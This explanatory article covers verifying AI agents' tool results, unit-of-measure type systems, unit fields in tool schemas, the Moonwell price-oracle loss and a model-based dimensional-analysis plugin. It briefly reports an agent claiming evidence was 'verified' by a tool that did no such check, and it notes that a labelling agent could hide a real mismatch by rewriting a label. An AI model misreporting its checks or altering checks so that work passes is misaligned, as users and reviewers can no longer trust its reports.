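Developers can prompt a model to check tool results, or they can have the software around the model require the check. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compared the two approaches on 31 maths problems, using a hidden program that replaced one tool result with a wrong one. Without any checking step, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 100% to 81.5%.

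In the compulsory version, the software held back the agent's first answer, prompted the agent to check its reasoning and tool use, and required it to submit again. Both models then scored 100%. In two other versions, the agent could choose to call a verification tool, and accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%. Agents used the optional verifier in only 7 of 54 trials in one version and 19 of 55 in the other, although using it nearly always led to a correct answer.

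Some of the successful checks were effectively invariant checks. Given the equation x² − 11x + 24 = 0, a faulty solver returned only the root 8. Haiku remarked that a quadratic typically has two solutions, factored the expression and found the missing root, 3. In another trial, a tool evaluated 2x² − 2 at x = 3 and returned 88/5. Whole numbers can't produce a fraction in that formula, so the result could be ruled out without calculating the answer, but Sonnet caught the error by calculating the correct value, 16.

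That shortcut limits what we can conclude from the perfect score, because the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, unlike a reservoir simulation. The fault also occurred only once per problem. In 11 of the 55 compulsory trials, the agent repeated the call and received the correct value, which it might have done without suspecting an error. Each model wrongly flagged a correct result in only 1 of 31 fault-free trials.

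When a model does better after being told to check its work, the improvement may come from the second attempt rather than the checking. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tested the two separately on 118 data-analysis tasks in which the first relevant tool result was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of the tasks in a single attempt, and on all of them when it started again from scratch with no instruction to check anything. When the second attempt instead included the first answer and an instruction to verify it, the success rate was only 90%. Adding a checklist of ranges, units, denominators and labels raised that to 97%, still no better than the plain retry.

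A retry works only if the tool gives a correct answer the second time. In a smaller test on public data, the researchers corrupted every value the agent needed, on the second attempt as well as the first. Retrying and reviewing each produced no correct answers in 48 runs. A simulator with a wrong unit in its code will likewise return the same wrong number however often the agent calls it.

A correct number can also be attached to the wrong thing, like the reading from the wrong tank. In one of Tao and Yin's examples, a tool reported the correct top revenue, $450,000, but attributed it to Store A instead of Store B. The swap can be detected only by checking the original rows of the table.

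An agent can also trust a checking tool too much. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, describes a run in which Gemini 3 Flash called a tool named verify_wellness_evidence, which doesn't assess whether the evidence is spatially plausible. The model still concluded that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment".

### Newer models and plausible errors

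Ten more recent models did no better on errors designed to look plausible. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave each model records of partly completed, real e-commerce workflows, each with one wrong value. For example, a profile tool might report that a user who mostly watches local football is interested in blockchain. The model could call the original tool again to get the right value. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

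The models noticed 21% to 34% of these errors, and Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the most. Task success was 72% to 83% with correct values and fell to 28% to 40% with wrong ones. The noticing rates are much lower than Kraishan's, but the definition is stricter, because the agent had to identify the problem and also take some step to fix it. By this definition, the models noticed only 47% to 59% of even explicit failures.

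Models noticed shifted numbers most often, at 34%, and categories that were too broad or too narrow least often, at 10%. None of these errors had to break a physical law, so they test whether a model notices that a result doesn't fit its context more than whether it notices that a result is physically impossible.

Agents that noticed an error didn't always fix it. Those that called the original tool again completed the task 66% of the time, compared with 39% for those that didn't. Some retrieved good data and then lost it. One agent reconstructed the correct timestamps, then changed its definition of the time window and picked the wrong comment.

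Zhang and colleagues also tried a stronger version of the instruction to check. Before using any tool result, the model had to treat it as potentially unreliable and take an extra step to consider whether to verify it. With this instruction, all three models they tested noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often. GLM-5.2 more than tripled its rate of repeat calls. Task success rose much less, and Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors without completing any more tasks.

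## Units-of-measure types: from F# to the data an agent receives

Telling a model to verify tool results still relies on the model to spot the bad ones, whereas unit types leave the check to the compiler. They make each number's unit part of its type, so the compiler can reject any formula with inconsistent units before the program runs. Microsoft's language F# has had unit types since 2008. They work well inside a program, but an agent's numbers come from outside it, where somebody has to state the unit and may get it wrong.

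### Units as lists of powers

Most programming languages will add a speed to a time because they store both as plain numbers. In *Dimension Types* (1994), Andrew Kennedy extended the language ML to prevent this by including a dimension, such as length, in each number's type. He later brought the idea to F#, which tracks units, such as the metre, rather than dimensions.

The *Units of Measure* chapter of the F# specification defines a unit as a product of base units raised to whole-number powers. Programmers declare the base units and write the unit in angle brackets after a constant, as in `9.81<m/s^2>`. Mechanics needs only three base units, so three whole-number powers specify any mechanical unit.

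| Quantity | Unit | Power of kg | Power of m | Power of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | kg | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Velocity | m/s | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Acceleration | m/s² | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Force | N | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Multiplying two quantities adds their powers column by column, dividing subtracts them, and taking a square root halves them. Addition and subtraction require equal powers in every column, and the result keeps the same unit. The order of the factors doesn't matter, so N m and m N are the same unit. A plain number has zero in every column.

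A function can also accept numbers in any unit. F# infers that a squaring function takes a number in any unit and returns one in that unit squared. Kennedy's variance function does the same for a list of numbers. Without this, a programmer would need a separate squaring function for each unit.

### Working out a unit that nobody wrote down

Programmers don't have to label every number, because the compiler can find a missing unit by solving equations. The tank from earlier held 0.5 m³ before a pump ran for 10 minutes. If a program calculates the new volume as 0.5 m³ + q × 10 min without stating the unit of the pump rate q, the compiler can write that unit as mᵃ minᵇ, where a and b are unknown integers.

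1. Multiplying q by 10 min adds one to the power of the minute, which gives mᵃ minᵇ⁺¹.
2. The addition requires this to equal m³, which is m³ min⁰.
3. So a = 3 and b + 1 = 0, which makes b = −1.

The pump rate is therefore in m³/min. If another line of the program supplies q in kg/min, the compiler reports an error.

The F# compiler rejects a formula when its unit equations have no solution. In an example from the F# specification, a function adds an area in m² to a time in seconds. Both terms would need the same power of the metre, but the area has power 2 and the time has power 0. Taking the square root of a volume in m³ also fails, because the result would have the unit mᵃ with 2a = 3, which no whole number satisfies.

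Other formulas have many solutions. *Types for Units-of-Measure in F#* (Kennedy, 2008) works through an example with two unknown units, u³ × v² = kg⁶. If a and b are the powers of the kilogram in u and v, then 3a + 2b = 6. The algorithm picks the unknown with the smallest coefficient, uses it to simplify the equation, and repeats.

1. The smallest coefficient is 2, on b. Replace b with c − a + 3, where c is a new unknown. The equation becomes 3a + 2(c − a + 3) = 6, which simplifies to a + 2c = 0.
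2. Now a has the smallest coefficient, 1, so a = −2c.
3. Putting this back into b = c − a + 3 gives b = 3c + 3.

Any integer c works. With c = 0, u is a plain number and v is in kg³. With c = −1, u is in kg² and v is a plain number. The compiler keeps the general form, and later lines of the program can narrow it down. Kennedy states in his 1994 paper that if a formula has any valid assignment of dimensions, the algorithm finds one general enough to cover all the others.

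This is convenient, since a programmer can label a few inputs and let the compiler infer the other units. But if someone labels a reading in litres as cubic metres, the compiler derives every later unit from that wrong label. The derived units are consistent with one another, so the compiler reports no error.

### Force minus mass times acceleration

Newton's second law states that the net force on an object equals its mass times its acceleration, so F − ma should be zero. Haynes (2026), in *Decidable By Construction*, uses this residual to show what a compiler with unit inference accepts. The units of the three relevant terms are:

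- F: kg¹ m¹ s⁻²
- m × a: kg¹ × m¹ s⁻² = kg¹ m¹ s⁻²
- m × v: kg¹ × m¹ s⁻¹ = kg¹ m¹ s⁻¹

F and m × a have the same power of every base unit, so the compiler accepts F − ma. If a programmer types velocity instead of acceleration, the power of seconds is −1 instead of −2, and the compiler rejects F − mv. This check doesn't require measurements or Newton's law.

For the same reason, it also accepts F + ma and F − 2ma. Acceptance means only that the subtraction makes sense. Haynes adds that treating the residual as a physical discrepancy requires the law itself and an analysis of the numerical error.

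The result of a unit check also depends on how the units are defined. An example in the F# specification defines the newton as `kg / m s^2`. Under the specification's rules, units written side by side are multiplied before the division, so this means kg/(m s²), which is the pascal, a unit of pressure. The correct definition is kg m/s². A program that copied the example would reject F − ma.

### Two units of one dimension

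F# doesn't represent dimensions, so it treats the metre and the foot as unrelated base units, like the metre and the second. This makes it stricter than a dimension check, which would allow a length in feet to be added to one in metres. If a program declared the newton and the pound-force as separate units and labelled every number correctly, it couldn't have mixed impulse in newton-seconds with impulse in pound-force seconds, the error that led to the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter.

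The drawback is that programmers have to write every conversion factor themselves. An example in Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)* converts grams to kilograms with `x / 1000.0<g/kg>`. The compiler checks that grams divided by grams per kilogram gives kilograms, but it doesn't check the 1000, so it would also accept 100. Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, cites such a mistake in a weather model, where an equation converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶.

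Allen's calculus is a small formal language in which each unit belongs to a dimension and conversion is a built-in operation. If x is a length in metres, then "x in ft" is the same length in feet. The compiler allows conversion only between units that share a dimension, so it rejects a conversion from metres to seconds. Addition still requires identical units, so the programmer must convert one of the values before adding metres to feet, which makes the conversion visible in the program.

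The factors come from a table of declarations, which a checker tests before the program runs. Suppose the table contains these three entries:

- yard = 3 foot
- foot = 0.3048 metre
- yard = 0.9 metre

The first two conversions make a yard 3 × 0.3048 = 0.9144 m, which contradicts the 0.9 m in the third. The checker rejects the table because 0.9144 ÷ 0.9 is 1.016 instead of 1. A program without this check might use 0.9 in one place and 0.9144 in another. The checker also rejects a table that declares the metre and the foot as lengths but gives no factor between them.

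Theorists had left conversion out of such languages because it breaks a useful guarantee. Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, proved that a program's behaviour doesn't change when its units do. For example, if a program multiplies two lengths, switching the inputs from metres to centimetres makes each input 100 times larger and the answer 10,000 times larger, which is the same area in square centimetres. A conversion from metres to feet breaks this guarantee because its factor of 3.28 depends on how long a metre is relative to a foot.

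Allen proves how much of Kennedy's guarantee remains when programs can convert between units. The results cover programs whose text contains no fixed quantity, such as "1 metre". Without conversions, such a program keeps the guarantee for every change of units. With conversions, it keeps the guarantee if all units of the same dimension change by the same factor. For example, doubling the table's values for the metre, the foot and the yard preserves the ratios between them, and conversions use only those ratios. Any other change alters at least one conversion, so no stronger guarantee is possible.

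The calculus also includes a procedure for determining how a wrong factor in the table would affect a program's answer. If the table gave the foot as 0.3 m, "x in ft" would be 1.6% too large. Converting x to feet and back to metres would still give the right answer, because the error cancels. Allen's ballistics example calculates a squared velocity from a distance in feet and reports it in metric units. The procedure shows that the example's answer depends on the square of the foot-to-metre ratio, so a 1% error in the foot would cause an error of about 2%.

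The procedure sometimes returns no verdict. For example, if y is already in feet, a wrong conversion factor in "(x in ft) + y" would change the first term but not y, so no single ratio describes the error.

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified all the theorems, though they assume exact arithmetic. The calculus has no loops or recursion, so nobody could yet write a simulator in it. Its check for contradictory conversion tables would still be useful in any program that converts tool results, because such a table can corrupt a correct reading.

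### What a unit check lets through

Torque and energy share a dimension. Habera and Zilian (2026), in *Automated Dimensional Analysis for PDEs*, write each dimension as a vector of powers, in which energy has length 2, mass 1 and time −2. Torque is force times the length of a lever, which gives the same vector. A program can therefore add a torque of 50 N m to an energy of 50 J without raising an error. A programmer could declare a separate base unit for torque, but force times length would no longer produce it, and every torque formula would need a manual conversion.

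Angles have no dimension, because an angle is the length of an arc divided by its radius. The sine function therefore accepts any plain number. Its input is in radians, so if a program passes 30 for an angle of 30 degrees, it gets −0.99 instead of 0.5.

Physicists sometimes remove dimensions on purpose. *CORSIKA 8* (Alameddine, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that simulates the particle showers that cosmic rays produce in the air. Its C++ code checks dimensions at compile time and converts every quantity to a base unit. But particle physicists like to set the speed of light to 1, which lets them write E² = p² + m² for energy, momentum and mass. A strict check would reject that formula because the three quantities have different dimensions, so the developers added an extra dimension for particle energies and use it for all three. The formula now passes, but the check would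 also accept code that mistakenly adds a mass to a momentum.

Temperatures are also awkward, because converting Fahrenheit to Celsius requires subtracting 32 as well as multiplying, while feet convert to metres by multiplication alone. A program that applies only the ratio between the two degrees would turn 72°F into 72 × 5/9 = 40°C instead of 22°C. Both are possible air temperatures, so a range check could easily miss the mistake. Kennedy mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit as harder cases in 1994, and Allen still leaves them for future work.

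Finally, a formula can have the right units and still be wrong. Kinetic energy is ½mv², but mv² has the same unit. If a program subtracts the tank's inflow instead of adding it, it calculates the new volume as 0.5 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.5 m³. The unit is correct, so a range check is needed to show that the answer is impossible.

### The unit disappears before the program runs

F# checks units while it compiles a program and then erases them. Microsoft describes the compiled number as equivalent to a double-precision number with no unit. Erasing the units saves time and memory and is safe inside the program. Allen proves that in a correctly typed program, removing the units and the run-time unit checks never changes the answer.

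A tool result arrives at run time, when the compiled program has no units left to compare it with. If the tool returns a bare 1,500, the programmer must have decided in advance what unit it is in. According to Microsoft's documentation, the F# function FloatWithMeasure takes any floating-point number and returns the same number with a unit. A programmer who expects cubic metres will use it to label the 1,500 as cubic metres, and the compiler will accept the label without checking that assumption, even if the value was in litres.

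In his 2008 talk, Kennedy reported that teams at Microsoft had tried the feature in machine learning, games, physics simulation and finance. They found that it caught real unit errors, and they asked for a way to assert the units of external code. Kennedy thought that such assertions "should be controlled", but FloatWithMeasure will attach any unit to any number.

Many simulators have no units to send. Habera and Zilian built their system because a widely used language for describing physical equations to simulation software treats every expression as dimensionless. The person running such a simulator chooses a consistent set of units and remembers it, but an agent that receives the output gets only the numbers unless the tool's author has written the units where the agent can see them.

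### Keeping the unit with the number

Some libraries keep the unit attached while the program runs. Pint, a Python library, stores each quantity as a number with a unit. If a program adds 200 litres to 1.5 m³, Pint converts the litres and returns 1.7 m³. If the program adds 2 kg or a bare 1,500 to 1.5 m³, Pint raises an error. Pint also accounts for temperature offsets, and by default it raises an error when a program adds two Celsius readings.

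F# finds a mismatch before the program runs, even in code that rarely executes, while Pint finds it only when the program reaches the faulty line. But Pint suits tool results better because the program can read the unit from the data instead of fixing it in advance. Pint also converts units automatically, which is a matter of taste. Allen requires programmers to ask for each conversion, partly because every conversion can introduce a rounding error, though that error is far too small to matter for a tank level.

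Neither approach can recover a unit that the tool didn't send. The same reading of 1,500 litres could reach the client in several forms:

| What the tool returns | What the client can do with it |
|---|---|
| `1500`, with litres mentioned only in the documentation | Assume a unit |
| `{"volume_L": 1500}` | Read the unit from the field name, if it knows the naming rule |
| `"1500 L"` | Parse the text with a library such as Pint |
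| `{"value": 1500, "unit": "L"}` | Look up the unit, compare its dimension and convert the value |

tianpan.co's *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units*, a practitioner's blog post from July 2026, recommends putting the unit in the field name. Its example is a refund tool that takes an amount of 4200, which is $42 if the tool counts cents and $4,200 if it counts dollars. Renaming the field "amount_cents" helps because the model has to write the word "cents" just before it writes the number. That reasoning applies to the arguments a model sends. In a tool result the model only reads the name, though it still helps to have the unit right beside the value.

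A separate unit field is easier for a program to process, but both sides must agree on the spelling. "Litre", "liter", "l" and "L" all mean the same thing. Standard codes solve this problem. The Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM), which is common in medical data, uses `L` for the litre, `m3` for the cubic metre and `Cel` for degrees Celsius. The codes are case-sensitive because `mg` is a milligram and `Mg` is a megagram, a billion times as much.

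UCUM also gives different codes to units that share a name. American surveyors used an older foot, `[ft_us]`, until the end of 2022. It is about two parts per million longer than the international foot, `[ft_i]`. The difference is about 2 mm per kilometre, which is irrelevant to a tank level but can matter in map coordinates measured from a distant origin.

Other fields have their own unit codes, such as `LTR` for the litre and `MTQ` for the cubic metre in a United Nations list for trade documents. A result should therefore name the list along with the code, as the health-record format FHIR does. Money has its own three-letter codes, and the blog post suggests returning `{"amount_minor": 4200, "currency": "USD"}`, where "minor" means the currency's smallest unit. An `amount_minor` of 4200 is $42 in dollars but ¥4,200 in yen, because the yen has no smaller unit in use. A program that always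 divides by 100 would get the yen amount wrong.

### What an output schema can require

Output schemas in Model Context Protocol have no built-in keyword for units, but they can still make the unit compulsory. The tool's developer can require a text field named "unit" and list its allowed values. A tool that returns a bare number then fails validation.

The protocol's July 2026 version lets tool authors use the full 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, including conditions, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change. Previously, a schema's top level had to describe an object and could do little more than list its fields and mark which were required. For the tank, a schema could now set a maximum of 2,000 if the unit is `L` and 2.0 if the unit is `m3`, which would catch a reading of 1,500 labelled `m3`. The same change lets a tool return a bare number, such as 42, as its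 entire structured result, so authors can now leave out even the field name.

Listing several permitted units in the schema is better than allowing only one. If the schema allows only `m3`, even software that measures in cubic yards has to label its values `m3`. Adding `L` and `[cyd_i]`, UCUM's code for the cubic yard, lets a tool report the unit it used.

JSON Schema can't convert units or do arithmetic across fields, so the balance check has to go in the client or in a separate program. It also doesn't represent litres as a unit of volume. It only checks whether the text in the unit field matches an entry in the list that the schema's author wrote.

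In practice, most tools don't send the structured data that a schema would check. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of 22 popular servers based on a June 2026 popularity list, examined the code that builds their results:

| What the server sends | Servers |
|---|---|
| JSON written out as text | 8 |
| Prose, markdown or another text format | 10 |
| Structured data and text | 3 |
| Text only, although the code defines a schema | 1 |

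The server for Supabase, a database service, defines schemas but then discards them, and its instructions tell clients to parse the JSON out of the text. The server for Tavily, a search service, receives detailed structured data and flattens it into titles, links and prose. These servers mostly handle documents, code and web pages, where a missing unit rarely matters. But if a developer copied one of them to build a tank-level tool, the tool would probably return text with no schema.

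### One checked tool result

Suppose the tank tool does return structured data, with UCUM codes. The agent asks for the volume in tank T-1 and the tool sends this:

```json
{
  "tank_id": "T-1",
  "reading": { "value": 1500, "unit": "L", "system": "UCUM" }
}
```

The client can process it in five steps before the model sees it.

1. It validates the result against the output schema, which requires all these fields and permits `L`.
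2. It compares the tank identifier with the one in the agent's request. They match.
3. It looks up `L` and finds the dimension length³, which is what a volume should have.
4. It converts the reading, 1,500 × 0.001 = 1.5 m³.
5. It runs the range check and the balance check from the earlier example, and the value passes both.

The client then gives the model a record like this:

```json
{
  "tank_id": "T-1",
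  "volume": { "value": 1.5, "unit": "m3" },
  "reported": { "value": 1500, "unit": "L" },
  "unit_source": "stated by tool",
  "checks": {
    "tank_id": "pass",
    "dimension": "pass",
    "range": "pass",
    "balance": "pass"
  }
}
```

The record keeps the original reading so that the model or a person can redo the conversion. The unit_source field shows whether the tool supplied the unit or the client assumed it. If the tool had sent 1,500 without a unit and the client had no schema to reject it, this field would be "assumed" and the dimension check would be marked "not possible".

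Suppose the tool's software measures in cubic yards but has the label `m3` hard-coded. The tool returns 1.96 labeled `m3`, and only the balance check catches the error, as in the earlier cubic-yard example. If the client had no record of how much water the pump had added, it couldn't run that check, and the model would receive 1.96 m³ marked as passing every check that ran.

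## The Moonwell price feed and dimension checks for code without unit types

Lending programs on a blockchain also receive numbers without units from outside, and they can move millions of dollars within seconds based on a single one. In February 2026 the lending service Moonwell used a token's price in ether as if it were the price in dollars. The number was correct, like the tank reading of 1,500 that was in litres. Moonwell's code is written in Solidity, which has no unit types, so the compiler couldn't detect the mismatch.

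### One missing multiplication

Moonwell's users deposit cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow other currencies against it. Smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) manage the loans. They get each currency's dollar price from an oracle, a service that copies outside data onto the blockchain.

The token in this case was cbETH, which represents ether deposited with the exchange Coinbase to earn rewards. The rewards accumulate, so one cbETH is worth about 1.12 ether (ETH). Its dollar price takes two numbers:

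1.12 ETH/cbETH × 1,964 USD/ETH ≈ 2,200 USD/cbETH

The ether units cancel, leaving dollars per cbETH. The ether price here is calculated from the other two figures. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the new oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate". Because it didn't multiply that rate by the dollar price of ether, the contracts valued a $2,200 token at $1.12.

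Chainlink, which supplies the data, publishes the feed's unit. Its page *cbETH-ETH Exchange Rate* lists ETH as the quote asset, meaning the currency of the price. But that label is on a web page, and the contract receives only a number.

A dimension check could have caught this if it had treated dollars and ether as different dimensions. That is sensible because no fixed factor converts one into the other, just as none converts litres into kilograms.

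### From a wrong price to bad debt

The faulty configuration took effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February, according to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous but detailed account. It was part of a routine upgrade to Moonwell's price feeds on the Base and Optimism blockchain networks.

When a borrower's collateral falls too low, Moonwell lets anyone repay some of the debt and take collateral at a discount in return. Bots compete to do this. Suppose a borrower had deposited one cbETH and borrowed $1,000. The contract now valued the cbETH at $1.12. A bot could repay about $1 and take the cbETH, which was worth $2,200, leaving a debt of $999 with no collateral. Lenders call this bad debt, because the borrower has little reason to repay it.

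CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026) reports that Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, counted 1,096.317 seized cbETH worth $2.44 million. The bots paid only about $1,200 for all of it at the false price.

A smaller group of users exploited the error by borrowing cbETH instead. Anyone with enough collateral to borrow $112 could take out 100 cbETH, worth $220,000, and keep it. The bad debt came to $1,779,045 across eleven currencies. According to Rekt, $1.03 million of it was owed in cbETH, $479,000 in a form of ether and $233,000 in the dollar token USDC.

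Anthias Labs noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the borrowing limit almost to zero. That stopped new loans but not the liquidation of existing collateral. Correcting the oracle took five days because it required a vote of Moonwell's token holders and a waiting period, and nobody could bypass either. CoinDesk describes the error as lasting only minutes, which is true of the unrestricted borrowing but not of the liquidations.

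Moonwell later proposed compensating about 181 borrowers for $2.68 million of losses, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026). About $310,000 would come from a treasury at once and the rest from future revenue over up to 12 months. At the plan's price of $2,200 per cbETH, the 1,096 tokens Anthias Labs counted would be worth $2.41 million. The plan's total is probably higher because it includes liquidations up to 18 February.

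### How much of this was the AI's fault?

A Moonwell developer had submitted the change on GitHub, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 listed as co-author. The security auditor Krum Pashov pointed this out, and many people blamed "vibe coding", which means letting a model write code with little human scrutiny.

The public evidence doesn't establish who picked the wrong feed. Rekt concludes that "the AI made the error", but its list of Claude's contributions doesn't include choosing the feed. The listed contributions are fixing the validation of a number type, avoiding creating the same oracle twice, removing an unused import and tightening a test. Claude did fail to flag the missing multiplication, as did the human reviewers and GitHub's AI tool Copilot, which reviewed all four changed files. Token holders then approved the proposal with 99.1% of the vote.

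According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, Pashov later softened his criticism and said that even senior developers could have made the mistake. He still faulted the project's testing. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, classifies the case as an AI incident but says a human could have introduced the flaw.

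The test that Claude tightened required the price to be greater than zero. This range check has no upper bound, and almost any wrong price, including 1.12, would satisfy its lower bound. Mikko Ohtamaa of the trading firm Trading Strategy similarly said that tests existed but none checked whether the price was plausible. He thought an automated test should have caught the error whoever wrote the code, which seems right.

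### A bound on sudden price changes

A rule that rejected any price more than 50% away from the last accepted one would have caught the error, since the price fell by 99.95%. It would also have caught an earlier failure at Moonwell in November 2025, when an oracle priced one wrsETH, another token tied to ether, at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that an attacker started borrowing against it within 30 seconds, and that Moonwell ended up with almost $3.7 million of bad debt. A unit check wouldn't have caught this failure, because the price was in the right unit, ether per wrsETH.

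Such a rule causes problems when a cryptocurrency really does crash. If a contract keeps using the old price, lenders can't seize the collateral while it is still worth something. In February, Moonwell could have made a better comparison, between the old and new configurations. The upgrade wasn't supposed to change any prices, so both should have given nearly the same price at the same moment. A test comparing them before the vote could have used a tolerance of 1% without false alarms from market crashes.

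Bounds can also be wrong. In March 2026 a different lending service, Aave, priced the token wstETH about 2.85% below its actual exchange rate, and liquidations of about $26 million followed, according to *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* (Miller, 2026). The cause was Aave's own safeguard, which caps the exchange rate at a ceiling calculated from an earlier rate and the time since then. The stored rate and time didn't match, so the ceiling was too low and the safeguard lowered a price that had been correct. TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, from a company that works for Aave, is about repaying the users.

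If Moonwell had made the opposite mistake, using the ether price without the 1.12 exchange rate, it would have valued cbETH at $1,964, about 11% too low. A 50% bound would accept that price, but a dimension check would reject it because its unit would be dollars per ether instead of dollars per cbETH.

| Price error | Unit check | 50% bound on sudden changes |
|---|---|---|
| Moonwell, February 2026: ether read as dollars | Fails | Fails |
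| Moonwell, November 2025: 1.65 million ether for one wrsETH | Passes | Fails |
| Hypothetical: ether's price used for cbETH | Fails | Passes |
| Aave, March 2026: price 2.85% too low | Passes | Passes |

### Writing units in comments

Solidity programmers who want unit checks have to write the units themselves, usually in comments. *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, explains how. It uses Reserve Protocol as a model, whose code labels a price as `D27{UoA/tok}`. The part in braces means units of account (such as dollars) per token. D27 is the scale, which means the program stores the price as a whole number whose last 27 digits come after the decimal point. Smart contracts normally store fractions this way, and a program that mixes two scales can be wrong by a factor of a billion.

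With labels like these, a reader can reject a formula without knowing what the program is for. For example, if a pool holds 400 of token A and 100 of token B, one B costs 4 A. A common measure of the pool's liquidity is the square root of the product of the two amounts, √(400 × 100) = 200. If a programmer calculates the price as A divided by liquidity, they get 400 ÷ 200 = 2. The dimension of that result is A/√(A × B) = √(A/B), the square root of a price, so the formula is wrong even though 2 looks like a reasonable price.

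Trail of Bits also found a real case while auditing CAP Labs. To price a share in a fund, the code called a function that converts shares into the underlying asset, but it passed in the token's number of decimal places instead of an amount of shares.

Suppose the token has 18 decimal places and each share has grown to 1.05 units of the asset. The function should receive 10¹⁸, which represents one whole share. If it receives 18 instead, it calculates 18 × 1.05 = 18.9 and rounds down to 18. The code then divides by 18 and gets 1, so the price leaves out the 5% growth. Any sensible range check would accept 1 because it is so close to the correct value of 1.05. A unit check would catch the error because the function expects an amount of shares and 18 is a count of decimal places.

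Automatic checkers for languages without unit types are much older than smart contracts. Osprey, which Lingxiao Jiang and Zhendong Su presented in 2006, checks C programs. The programmer labels some variables with their units, and Osprey infers the units of the others and finds contradictions.

A 2017 checker for robot software, by John-Paul Ore and colleagues, doesn't need the programmer to label anything. Robot programs often exchange data through shared libraries whose fields have standard units, such as metres per second for a velocity. The checker starts from those fields and follows the numbers through the code, so it can infer little about programs that don't use the libraries. A checker for smart contracts could similarly start from Chainlink's listings, which give the currency of each price.

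Without such a library, programmers have to spend time labelling units themselves. Trail of Bits recommends labelling every stored variable, input and output, including the scale, and adding a comment wherever the code converts one unit to another. Programmers then have to update the comments whenever the code changes. The compiler ignores comments, so it won't report an error when one is out of date.

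### A language model that writes the labels

In a follow-up post, Trail of Bits' *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin*, the company hands the labelling to a language model. The plugin runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Many security plugins ask a model to look for bugs and judge which ones are real. This one asks it to label the numbers in the program, so that an error shows up as two labels that don't agree. It works in four phases:

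1. An agent reads the code and lists the base units that all its numbers are built from, along with common combinations. For a lending service, the list might include dollars, ether and cbETH. The agent saves it in a file that the other agents can read.
2. Several agents each take a batch of files and write labels into the code as comments. They label stored variables, function inputs, declarations and the parts of complicated formulas.
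3. The plugin carries these labels along to the functions that call each piece of code and the functions it calls. It also labels files that the first pass skipped. Some labels turn out to be too general or badly guessed, because the unit of a function's input may be unclear until an agent reads that function. The plugin tries to repair these and sets aside the ones it can't.
4. The plugin compares labels wherever a number moves or enters a calculation: in assignments, in arithmetic, between functions, in returned values and in calls to outside programs. It then grades the mismatches by severity and writes a report.

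For example, one formula in the code of Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, multiplies a slope by the ratio of two price differences. Its label is `D18{1} = (D18{price} - D18{price}) * D18{1} / (D18{price} - D18{price})`. The price units cancel, so the right side is a plain number, written as `{1}`, which matches the unit on the left.

Trail of Bits calls the comparison mechanical, but it is less strict than a compiler's check. The repairs in the third phase are a weak point, because an agent could hide a real mismatch by changing the label that exposed it. The company warns that language models will always make some errors and doesn't expect the plugin to find every bug.

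Catching Moonwell's error depends on labelling the units correctly at the start. The contract should store dollars per cbETH, but the feed supplies ether per cbETH, so the assignment fails the check if the model labels both correctly. But the mistake was in the choice of feed, and code that reads a price looks much the same whichever feed it uses. If the model saw a variable called "price" and labelled the feed's answer in dollars, it would repeat the original mistake and the check would pass. To avoid this, the model would have to look up the feed's unit on Chainlink's page or in the feed's own description.

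### What the 93% measures

Trail of Bits tested the plugin on dimension errors found in several of its audits. It compared the plugin with a plain prompt, using 10 samples per codebase.

| Method | Average recall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensional-analysis plugin | 93% | 12% |
| Plain prompt | 50% | 20% |

Recall is the share of known errors that a method finds. The 43-point gap is large compared with either spread, so it probably isn't just luck. Repeated runs are the right way to test a tool whose answers vary. But the audits are unpublished, and the company doesn't give the number of codebases or errors, so outsiders can't repeat the test or judge how varied the errors were.

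The bigger omission is the false-alarm rate. A tool that flagged every line of code would have 100% recall and be useless. The third phase exists partly because the first labels create mismatches that aren't bugs, so the false-alarm rate could be substantial. Without that rate, a developer can't tell how long the plugin's report will take to check.

### Checking the model's labels

Labelling is easier in physics because reference works already list the dimensions of most quantities. *AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026) describes a system that takes a description of a physical problem and a table of data, then works out which dimensionless combinations of the quantities matter. The system first uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to state what each variable means and propose its dimension as a list of powers.

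The system then searches a library of 247 physical quantities. It searches by the variable's name, its supposed meaning and the problem description, but leaves out the proposed powers so that a wrong guess can't bias the search towards an entry that agrees. The model reviews up to three entries per variable and marks its proposal as passed, conflicting or uncertain. The system also compares the powers one by one with those in the entries the model cites. If they conflict, the model must revise its proposal, up to two times by default. Once the dimensions are accepted, ordinary algebra software takes over.

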